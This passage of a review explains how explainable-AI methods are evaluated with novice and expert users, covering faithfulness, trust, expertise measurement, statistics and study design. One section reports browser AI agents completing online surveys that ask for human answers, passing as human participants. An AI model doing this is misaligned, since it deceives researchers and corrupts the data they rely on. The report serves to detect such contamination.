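# Evaluating AI explanations with novice and expert users

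## What these studies measure

Explainable AI research tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many current models are black boxes, meaning they perform so many calculations that nobody can follow how, say, a loan application led to a refusal. Explanation methods give people something they can interpret, such as a chart, a highlighted image or a few sentences. User studies test whether these explanations help. Researchers show participants the explanations and ask for ratings, and in many studies they also set a task with right and wrong answers.

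Participants can have two kinds of expertise. Domain expertise is trained skill in the task the AI advises on, such as reading scans or assessing loans. AI expertise is knowledge of how machine-learning models and explanation methods work. A novice lacks whichever kind the study is about, so a radiologist can be both a domain expert and an AI novice.

"The explanation helped" can mean that people found it clear, could then predict what the model would do, trusted the model more, or made better decisions. These outcomes are not reliably correlated, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the others.

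### One decision, five explanations

A hypothetical bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default, based on an application form and two years of account balances. The model recommends refusal whenever the estimate exceeds 30%. For one applicant, the estimate is 38%. A loan officer who asks why could receive any of five different answers.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), starts from the model's average estimate and divides the gap between that average and the estimate for this applicant, so that the parts add up:

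$$20\% + 14 + 9 - 5 = 38\%$$

Here the average estimate is 20%. High debts add 14 percentage points, the account balances add 9, and a long spell in the same job subtracts 5. Each of these changes to the average is a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. It is the change in the estimate from adding a feature to those already included, averaged over every possible order of adding them. With many features there are too many orders to compute, so the software usually approximates the values.

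A heatmap shows importance scores as colours over the input. Radiologists see them as coloured patches on a scan. For the loan applicant, a heatmap might shade four months of the balance curve. The loan officer can see which months the model relied on, but not whether the overdraft, a missing salary payment or one large withdrawal made the difference.

Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one, such as three earlier applicants with comparable files, two of whom defaulted. The officer has to work out what they have in common. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have advised approval if the applicant's debts had been 3,000 euros lower. This is useful to the applicant, but it doesn't show how much the other inputs mattered, and a different small change might also have led to approval.

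Finally, a language model can write a paragraph explaining that the applicant owes a lot relative to their income and has often overdrawn the account. Most people would probably find this the easiest of the five to read.

Researchers have studied some of these types much more than others. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found feature importance in 58 of 82 user studies. SHAP was the most common single method, with 17 studies, followed by the heatmap method Grad-CAM, with 7. Outside image data, *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) found feature importance in 44 of 73 papers. Most of those papers (51) looked only at local explanations, which, like the five above, explain a single decision. Global explanations describe how the model behaves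 in general.

### Why a clear explanation can be wrong about the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output. Most explanation methods work on a finished model, and many replace its calculations with something simpler. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such methods rarely capture the model's reasoning in full, and that two of them can disagree about the same prediction.

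Suppose the bank's model relied heavily on the applicant's postcode. A separate language model that is given only the application and the verdict can still write a sensible paragraph about debts and overdrafts, because those are the usual reasons for refusing a loan. The paragraph would be clear but false as an account of the bank's model. Kim and colleagues make the general point that users can find an explanation understandable, trustworthy and sufficient even when it misrepresents the model.

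Participants usually cannot check an explanation's faithfulness, so researchers compute it. One method is to alter or delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Another is to use artificial data in which the researcher has planted the decisive feature, and measure how much the explanation overlaps with that feature. Both methods have known weaknesses. Scores from the first depend on exactly how researchers alter the inputs, and in the second, the model may have learned to reach the right answer without using the planted feature.

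Baer and colleagues tested whether such scores matter to people. They simulated both the data and the AI, so they knew which stretch of each curve decided the AI's answer. They then showed 200 participants heatmaps that overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one level. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer in 20 more trials without feedback. They were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with 100% overlap, only some participants predicted well above chance.

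In the same experiment, participants' questionnaire ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. This analysis was exploratory, with about 50 people per group, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, self-ratings are least informative about understanding when the explanation is misleading, and participants cannot tell whether it is misleading.

### Three pairs that come apart

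Perceived clarity is how clear a person says an explanation is, and perceived understanding is how well they say they understand the AI or its explanation. Actual understanding is how well they do on questions about the AI that have checkable answers. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compares ratings with test results. Its 189 online participants chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to get the most money over a lifetime. During practice, a third of them received informative explanations (for example, this person will live long, so waiting for a higher monthly payment pays off), another third received empty ones that only restated that the recommended age was the best, and the rest received none.

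In a later test without help, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average and the empty group by 3.05. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The result is narrower than it sounds. Two of the three statements behind that satisfaction score concern enjoyment, and on a separate rating of whether the explanations had helped, the data showed neither a clear difference between the groups nor equality. The test also concerned the pension rules behind the advice, which is close to a test of understanding the AI but not identical with one. Still, anyone who had asked only about satisfaction would have missed the better explanation. (People also tend to lower their ratings of their own understanding once they have to use it, an effect known as the illusion of explanatory depth.)

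Trust is the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice or moving towards it. The literature blurs the two, partly through its vocabulary. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, refers to questionnaire answers as self-reported trust and to agreement with the model as observed trust, although the latter is reliance. It cites work in which users said that they trusted a model but then did not follow its suggestions. It also lists a study of medical advice in which explanations increased agreement with the AI but did not significantly change reported trust.

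It can be rational to overrule a model one trusts or to follow one that one distrusts. A loan officer may think well of the model but overrule it on one file because she knows that the applicant's employer is about to close. Another may distrust the model but follow it because he is tired or short of time. Explanations are usually meant to encourage appropriate reliance, which means following advice only when it is right or better than one's own judgement. The rate at which people agree with the model doesn't measure this, because it rises just as much when they accept bad advice.

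Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on limited mental resources, and cognitive effort is how much of those resources a person uses in response. If the invented bank replaces its three-bar SHAP chart with one of twenty bars, the load goes up. One officer spends a minute working through the bars, while her colleague looks at the longest bar for four seconds and moves on. A researcher who has only a log of reading times might conclude that the colleague found the chart easy, when he may have skipped it because it was hard. According to Rong and colleagues, most studies of workload use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how taxing a task was. One study instead timed how long people took to memorise an explanation, which may give different results from the questionnaire.

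### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted tests by how closely each one resembles real use.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. For a system meant to help doctors diagnose, researchers have doctors use it to make diagnoses and check whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task. A recent application-grounded study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), had participants with domain expertise score arousals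 (brief shifts towards waking) in sleep recordings. Participants rated their trust at 7.3 for the AI without explanations, 8.8 for the AI with explanations, and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. The study concludes that some of this trust was misplaced. That may be true, but establishing it requires comparing the ratings with how often the AI and the scorers were right.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one, so that lay people can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output, as in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Researchers now commonly call these simplified tasks "proxy tasks", although Doshi-Velez and Kim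 reserved that term for tests without people.

In those tests, called functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer scores a formal property of the explanation, such as its faithfulness or how few features it mentions. They are cheap and fast. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property is worth having, but researchers tend to skip those experiments. The flat stretch between 70% and 55% in the heatmap experiment suggests that a developer could raise a method's faithfulness score by fifteen points in that range without improving users' understanding.

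*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) and *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still organise their accounts of evaluation around this scheme. The second paper is on language models that write out their reasoning. The scheme is awkward for comparing novices with experts because it ties the kind of person to the kind of task. Lay people are often the real users, as when patients or social media users consult a system meant for them. Kim and colleagues therefore counted lay end-users separately. Of 77 user studies, 26 involved expert end-users, 18 involved lay end-users, and 33 recruited lay people who would never use the system.

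### How often anyone asks the users

Estimates of how many explainable AI papers include a human evaluation differ by more than a factor of twenty. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which they could confirm a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search only considered papers whose title or abstract had a word like "user" or "human" just before one like "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study" would have been missed. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading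 AI conferences had evaluated with users. One in five is the safer figure for papers at such venues, though it still means that most explanation methods were not tested with users.

Researchers who run user studies mostly ask participants for opinions. In the review by Kim and colleagues, 46 of the 77 studies measured trust in the AI system, 31 understanding of it, 22 satisfaction with the explanation and 20 performance on the task. The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which inflates the counts for trust and understanding. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed measures of the explanation itself in 121 user studies. Usefulness, satisfaction and understandability were among the most frequent, and only 13 of 126 measurements came from logs of behavior such as clicks or time spent.

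Another 14 measurements in that review concerned accuracy and fidelity, and researchers again relied mostly on participants' judgement. An engineer can judge whether an explanation names the real fault in a ventilation unit, but cannot tell by looking whether it names what the model based its output on.

Only 34 of the 121 studies reported their participants' level of AI knowledge, and 57 reported their level of domain knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that studies with expert end-users had an average of 24 participants, compared with 165 in studies with lay people who were not the intended users.

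### Statistical terms

A few terms recur in nearly every published study. Suppose the fictional bank recruits 40 loan officers (domain experts) and 40 people with no training in lending (domain novices) and asks both groups how clear the SHAP chart is.

A Likert item is a statement with graded answers. For example, participants might rate "The chart was clear to me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This item measures perceived clarity, which is a construct, meaning something that can't be observed directly. Researchers therefore usually ask several items about a construct and average the answers into a scale.

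Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Validity is whether it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. The usual figure for reliability in this literature is Cronbach's alpha, which rises as people's answers to the items go up and down together:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{total}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across participants, and $\sigma_{total}^2$ is the variance of the participants' summed scores. If the novices' answers to three clarity items have variances of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and their sums have a variance of 12.96, then alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 6/12.96), or about 0.81. Many researchers accept anything above 0.7, but a high alpha does not prove that a scale is valid. People will tend to give the same answer to two statements about enjoying an AI agent, like those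 in the satisfaction scale of Shymanski and colleagues, whatever they thought of the explanations.

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. If the novices average 5.4 and the loan officers 4.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group, d is 0.5, which by convention is a medium-sized effect.

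A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the difference of 0.6 points, the interval is 0.07 to 1.13. With 24 loan officers instead of 40, the average size of an expert study in Kim and colleagues' review, the interval for the same difference would be −0.02 to 1.22. Because that range includes zero, the bank could no longer rule out that the groups agree.

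The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. With 40 people in each group it is about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a paper would report the difference as significant. A p-value above the threshold does not show that two groups are the same. Showing that requires an equivalence test, for which the researcher sets in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Shymanski and colleagues ran such a test, with half a point as the limit, before concluding that empty and informative explanations had left people equally satisfied with the agent.

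## Choosing the novices and the experts

The 40 loan officers in the hypothetical bank study know lending, but most have probably never trained a machine-learning model, and none has met the applicants whose files the study uses. Whether they count as experts depends on whether the researcher means domain expertise, AI expertise or familiarity with the particular case. In a hospital, different people tend to have these three kinds of knowledge.

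| | Domain expertise (medicine) | AI expertise | Familiarity with the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Usually none | Usually none | High: knows the symptoms and the history at first hand |
| Physician | High within their own specialty | Usually little | High for their own patient, none for an anonymous scan |
| Data scientist | Usually little | High | None beyond the patient's row in the data |

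The groups should differ in the kind of knowledge the research question is about. To learn whether heatmaps help emergency doctors more than radiologists, a researcher needs groups with different domain expertise but similar AI expertise. If the question is whether people can read a SHAP chart without training in machine learning, the groups should differ in AI expertise and know the domain equally well. Familiarity with the cases matters when the question is whether people notice that an explanation has left something out. It is also the easiest of the three to assign at random, for example by having each loan officer study a random half of the files the day before.

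Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They distinguish formal knowledge (from courses and textbooks), instrumental knowledge (from practice with tools) and personal knowledge (from lived experience). Each can concern machine learning, the data domain or the wider social setting. A loan applicant from a district that banks once refused to serve may have no formal knowledge of lending, yet see at once what is wrong with a model that relies on postcodes. A researcher who classes her as a novice could mistake her objection for a misunderstanding.

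When Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues applied this scheme to their 82 healthcare studies, they found 116 groups of participants, only nine of which had knowledge of both the domain and AI. For most groups, the level of AI knowledge was unknown. Only three studies looked at how people who had lived with a condition responded to explanations about it.

A study can separate the two kinds of expertise by recruiting people with every combination. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for image-recognition models, did this with machine learning and birdwatching. It recruited six people who knew both, six who knew neither, six who knew only machine learning, and six who knew only birdwatching. Six people per combination are too few for a useful numerical comparison, but the design helps researchers avoid mistaking the effect of one kind of expertise for that of the other.

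### Physicians reading X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) ran one of the larger comparisons of domain experts and novices. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, they recruited 106 radiologists as experts and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine as novices. The second group counted as novices because they have little formal training in reading chest X-rays, though they often look at them.

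Each participant reviewed eight cases online, each with a short history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. In a random half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. A senior radiologist had prepared all of the advice, including the arrows. The experiment therefore tests how physicians react to explanations of this form and provides no evidence about whether a real model's explanations are faithful.

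Across the six cases the researchers could analyse, the arrows raised the novices' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). The novices also rated the advice with arrows slightly higher, while the radiologists' ratings did not change significantly.

Explanations had a significant effect for novices and a non-significant one for experts, but this does not establish that the effect differs between the groups. The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 9 for the gap of 2.25 points. The radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right 95% of the time with arrows and the AI label. On the hardest case, the arrows seem to have helped them considerably too.

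A more serious limitation is that all the advice was correct. Physicians scored a point by agreeing with it, so someone who accepted every diagnosis without opening an image would have had a perfect score. The arrows may have helped the novices see the abnormality, or only made them more likely to accept the advice. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this danger. In their earlier experiment with the same cases, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

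Later studies have not produced a clear rule about who benefits. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other physicians predicted outcomes for real patients, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP chart. For one outcome, sensitivity (the share of positive cases they identified) rose from 0.68 to 0.83 among the specialists and from 0.77 to 0.90 among the other physicians. The gains were similar, but the physicians received the prediction and the chart together, so it is unclear how much the chart contributed.

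*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a model's estimate separately from the effect of its explanation. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw its explanation, though the second drop was not significant. Some of them did worse with the explanation than without it. Neither clinical experience nor anything else the researchers knew beforehand predicted who would benefit. With ten people, however, only a correlation stronger than about 0.63 would have been significant, so experience may still matter. The participants were also less expert at this task than their job titles suggest, because sonographers normally establish a foetus's age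 by measuring it, and nobody had trained these ten to judge it by eye.

### How to tell who is an expert

Years of practice are easy to ask about, but they measure exposure more than skill. In the X-ray experiment, the novices had practised medicine for an average of 10.8 years and the radiologists for 9.5, so sorting physicians by experience would have ranked the novices, on average, above the radiologists. Similarly, a loan officer with twenty years in mortgages may never have assessed a business loan.

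*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most studies rely on self-ratings, which measure only how much participants think they know. It recommends that researchers also report education, role, years of experience or certificates. People compare themselves with their colleagues, so a modest data scientist can give a lower self-rating than a confident hobbyist. Describing each point on the scale helps, and it shows readers how a study separated novices from experts. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, people who knew the basics of machine learning and could hold a short conversation about it rated themselves 3 out of 5 and counted as novices. Those who had taken a course rated themselves 4 and counted as experts, which may seem a low threshold.

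A knowledge test replaces opinion with checkable answers. It will underrate people whose skill is hard to put into words and overrate students who know the textbook but have never made a lending decision. Participants at home can also look up the answers. The test should come before the explanations, since participants may otherwise learn the answers from them.

The most specific method is to ask participants about their familiarity with each item, for example, "Have you dealt with a case like this before?" This identifies experts working outside their specialty, such as a mortgage specialist assessing a business loan. However, people can feel familiar with something they have misunderstood, and a fluent explanation may strengthen that feeling, so the question should come before the AI's advice. A careful study could recruit participants by role, check their expertise with a short test, and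 then ask about their familiarity with each case.

Students often stand in for experts because they are easier to find. In the healthcare review, 75 of the 82 studies had participants with formal medical knowledge, a category that includes students and residents, but only 56 had participants with extensive practical knowledge. Some of the other studies may have had such participants without reporting it. A medical student knows the theory but has seen few cases go wrong and has rarely been responsible for a decision. Students are suitable participants if the tool is meant for them. Otherwise, a finding that "experts" and novices respond alike may only mean that the "experts" had little practical experience.

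Splitting a scale at its median creates experts by arithmetic. Suppose the invented bank gives 80 loan officers a lending test and calls the lower half novices. Two officers with 10 and 11 points out of 20 now belong to different groups, while those with 11 and 20 points belong to the same one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the split also shrinks their correlation $r$ with any outcome:

$$r_{split} = r\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,r$$

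This reduces precision about as much as discarding 36% of the participants, or 29 of the 80 officers. It is better to keep the scores as they are and estimate how the outcome changes with each additional point.

### Differences that come with expertise

Researchers can randomly assign people to explanations, but they can't randomly assign expertise. Loan officers differ from members of an online panel in much more than their knowledge of lending. They are probably older, and they are used to answering for bad loans. They may also take part during paid working hours because a manager asked them to. Panel members receive a small fee and usually lose nothing by being wrong. If the officers study an explanatory chart for longer, their expertise is only one possible reason.

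In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists rated their own AI knowledge higher than the other physicians did, which mixes the two kinds of expertise. Gaube and colleagues included this rating in a regression, a model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Such adjustments only work for factors that researchers have measured well. They can also remove too much, since holding years of practice constant takes out part of what makes someone an expert. Some differences are easier to reduce in advance. The bank could recruit its novices among branch staff who don't handle loans, offer both groups the same bonus for accuracy and ask everyone to justify their decisions.

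Randomising the explanation within each group gives a sound estimate of its effect on the officers and on the novices. If the two effects differ, the difference could still come from age or motivation rather than expertise. Readers often cannot check whether the groups differed in age, because 61 of the 121 studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues did not report it.

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) examined whether age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits predicted users' engagement, perceived understanding, actual understanding or trust. The 149 participants were recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They spent 20 minutes checking comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the ten most influential words highlighted.

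Nimmo and colleagues found clear predictors only for actual understanding. Older people scored lower, and so did people who were more open to new ideas. Together, the personality traits and age explained about a tenth of the variation in scores. The result for openness is odd, and the researchers suspect it came from their ten-item personality questionnaire, which is known to measure that trait poorly. Perceived and actual understanding were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.014.

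Previous experience with AI predicted nothing, but this is weak evidence about AI experts because the study had hardly any. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody rated their experience above 6, and the average was about 3. The conclusion that lay users are more alike than different is reasonable for one system and one kind of explanation. But age is worth considering in any comparison of novices and experts, because each additional year was associated with a score 0.065 points lower on the 15-point test of understanding. If the same held in the loan study, officers who were 15 years older than the novices would score about one point lower for reasons unrelated to lending.

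By contrast, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* that the style of explanation lay people preferred varied with personal traits, cognitive load and the kind of decision. Participants judged six styles in written scenarios, including a refused loan. Both findings can be true, since people may prefer different explanations and still understand a given one about equally well.

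### Recruiting people, and making sure they are people

Experts are scarce and busy, so they are hard to recruit. Gaube and colleagues wanted 128 physicians in each of two groups but fell short in both, despite sending invitations to hospitals across the United States and Canada. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* had eight sleep scorers. Many others declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that they would be giving away expert knowledge. Those who decline for these reasons presumably trust AI less than those who take part, so the volunteers' ratings probably overstate the profession's trust in AI.

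Researchers usually recruit novices from online panels, where participants don't always pay attention. To catch this, they insert attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, and look for implausibly fast responses. Nimmo and colleagues, for instance, examined the logs for people who spent one to three seconds on a comment. These methods are much less useful for catching participants who have a chatbot answer the questions.

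In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how many online survey participants appeared to use AI. In July and August 2025, they ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 Americans on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted to using AI. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

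The gap between the two platforms is far too large to be chance, but neither figure is exact. Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm their suspicions, and 8% is only four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 2% to 19%. Earlier estimates that they cite, from different platforms and methods, mostly lie between 21% and 46%. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) also notes that classifiers, behavioural signs and self-reports produce different estimates.

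Several common ways of detecting or preventing chatbot use did not work well. Suspected chatbot users took, if anything, longer than other participants. They also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question that chatbots answer easily (67% correct against 91%), perhaps because these participants used the chatbot only for open questions and clicked through the rest. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to many useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI coincided with an encouraging but not statistically significant fall in suspected use, from 8% to zero.

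Open-ended attention checks worked better. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants did. Xu and Malkin recommend such questions, along with recording paste events, asking people at the end whether they used AI, and reading the answers.

AI agents that operate a browser can complete a whole survey without the participant pasting anything. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Anthropic's Claude agent often completed the standard survey but always refused the version that asked for human answers, while Perplexity's agent completed that version in 7 of 30 attempts. Agents have improved quickly since then, and a determined participant could instruct one to lie, so these refusals offer limited protection.

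Contamination is worse than random noise when comparing novices and experts because it probably affects one group more than the other. Suppose the bank's loan officers and genuine novices would both give the SHAP chart an average clarity rating of 4.8, and chatbot answers average 6.5. If 8% of the novice sample consists of chatbot answers, its average rises to 4.9. At 84%, it rises to 6.2, and the bank would report that novices find the chart much clearer than experts do. On a test of understanding, contamination could raise or lower the novices' average score, depending on whether people let the chatbot answer or click at random.

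### Language models as substitute participants

Some researchers deliberately use language models as participants to save money and time. In an early attempt in this field, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated one user study with seven models as participants and reproduced most of its conclusions.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended the idea to 14 models and five studies. They asked only whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as people had. If a model's average rating for explanation $i$ is the human average $\mu_i$ plus an error $\epsilon_i$, the order of two explanations is sure to survive when

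$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose novices in the loan study rate the SHAP chart 5.4 and a counterfactual 5.0. A model that overrates both by 1 point still ranks them correctly, but one that overrates the chart by 0.5 and the counterfactual by 1.0 ranks the counterfactual higher, even though its errors are no larger.

The average rank correlation between models and people was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This is less impressive than it looks because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions has a 50% chance of a correlation of 0.5 or more. Agreement was weaker in the only study whose human participants were domain experts, in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model. The average there was 0.57, and two of the Claude models tended towards the opposite order.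 Kenny and colleagues see the method as a complement to user studies, for instance to choose which explanations to test on people.

Simulated participants are particularly poorly suited to studying differences between groups. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) replaced people with models in an experiment on judging news headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects, but not reliably their size or how much it varied across groups. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared 30 people with GPT-4o, by then an old model, and found signs of bias and shallow judgement in the model's responses. Newer models may well do better, but a researcher can only find out by collecting human answers too. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate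 Human Psychology*, recommend doing so for every new application, because models and people answered differently when small changes in wording altered a question's meaning. This happened even with a model trained on data from psychological experiments. If a bank asked a language model to answer first as a loan officer and then as a novice, any difference between the answers would mostly reflect how the model portrays the two groups.

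## Choosing the task, the comparison and the AI's errors

Once the hypothetical bank has found its participants, it has to decide what they will do. They could predict what the model will recommend for each applicant, which is a proxy task, or approve or refuse loans themselves with the model's help. The bank must also choose what to compare the explanation with, how often the model will be wrong, and what it will pay participants for. Each choice can change the result, even if the explanation stays the same.

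### Predicting the AI or making the decision

The best-known evidence on proxy tasks comes from two experiments with photographs of meals. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate. Its answers came with either an example-based explanation, which showed four other plates the AI treated as similar, or a rule-based explanation, which listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

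In the first experiment, 183 online workers did a proxy task. They saw each meal with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. Each worker did this for 24 meals, 12 with each kind of explanation. Their predictions were right 64% of the time with both kinds, but they trusted the AI slightly more when it gave examples (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale). 62% said they would rather use the AI with examples to assess meals.

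In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, again 12 of each kind. They trusted the AI more when it gave rules than when it gave examples (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred the AI that gave rules. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples and 48% of the time with rules. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either kind of explanation (78% and 81%).

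A developer who ran only the proxy task would have chosen the examples. If the developer had instead run the real task and asked people which AI they trusted, they would have chosen the rules, which left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect the reason is effort. People can't predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, so they favour the kind that takes less work. In the first group, 61% said the rules took more thinking. People who make their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. A list of ingredients may then make the AI look competent even if nobody checks it. This is plausible, but the experiments did not record how closely people read the explanations.

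The reversal is probably real, since Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Its cause is less certain because the experiments differed in more than the task. Participants in the second were paid 5 dollars instead of 2, were asked about trust more often, and saw explanations that also stated the AI's recommendation. The result for wrong advice is based on only three AI errors per person for each kind of explanation.

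Researchers still use prediction tasks, but some now make weaker claims about what the results show. Baer and colleagues defend theirs as a minimal requirement, arguing that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it doesn't help people predict the AI's output when they have no other knowledge to draw on. They accept that an explanation that helps people predict the output may still not improve their decisions. The argument works for explanations meant to teach people how a model behaves, but some useful explanations would not meet this requirement. For example, an arrow on an X-ray can help a physician check one diagnosis without helping her predict what the model will conclude about the next patient.

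Prediction tasks have an advantage over real decisions. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) notes that they are so close to what the model does that people's accuracy reflects both how well they understood the explanation and how faithful it is. Testing explanations in the real setting shows more about what users need, but it takes longer and makes faithfulness hard to measure.

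Prior knowledge can skew a comparison of novices and experts when the task is to predict the model's output. A loan officer may predict what a sensible lender would do, which will be wrong wherever the model isn't sensible. A borrower who doesn't think like a lender might do better. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial curves that nobody had intuitions about, and Buçinca and colleagues avoided it by telling people the true fat content.

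For a decision to be real, participants also need some reason to make it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* criticises studies in which online workers decide on college admissions, because people with no stake in a task put in less effort. The second meal experiment has a mild form of this problem, since nobody was going to eat the meals.

### One explanation per person, or several

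Buçinca and colleagues showed each person both kinds of explanation, which makes the comparison within-subjects. In a between-subjects comparison, each person sees only one kind. Within-subjects comparisons need fewer people, because someone who gives high ratings to everything raises both averages equally. Suppose $N$ people rate two charts for clarity, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two ratings. The variance of the difference between the average ratings is

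$$\text{within: } \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N} \qquad \text{between: } \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

If each participant's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a between-subjects study needs four times as many people as a within-subjects study for the same precision. This matters a great deal if the participants are cardiologists, who are hard to recruit.

The drawback is that people remember what they have learned. A loan officer who has learned from 12 SHAP charts that the model weights overdrafts heavily will still know this when the charts are removed, so her next 12 decisions are a poor test of advice without explanation. Researchers usually vary the order of the conditions (counterbalancing), which spreads such effects evenly across conditions but does not remove them. Seeing two charts in succession also draws attention to differences that a user with only one chart would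 not notice.

Showing every participant several explanations is therefore best for finding out which one people prefer. Separate groups are safer for measuring how an explanation affects understanding or decisions, especially if one condition has no explanation. Buçinca and colleagues combined the two designs by showing both kinds of explanation to the same people but using separate groups for the conditions without explanations.

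### What to compare the explanation with

A baseline is the condition against which researchers measure an explanation's effect. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), most studies used a version of the system without explanations as the baseline. Researchers can use other baselines to answer different questions.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
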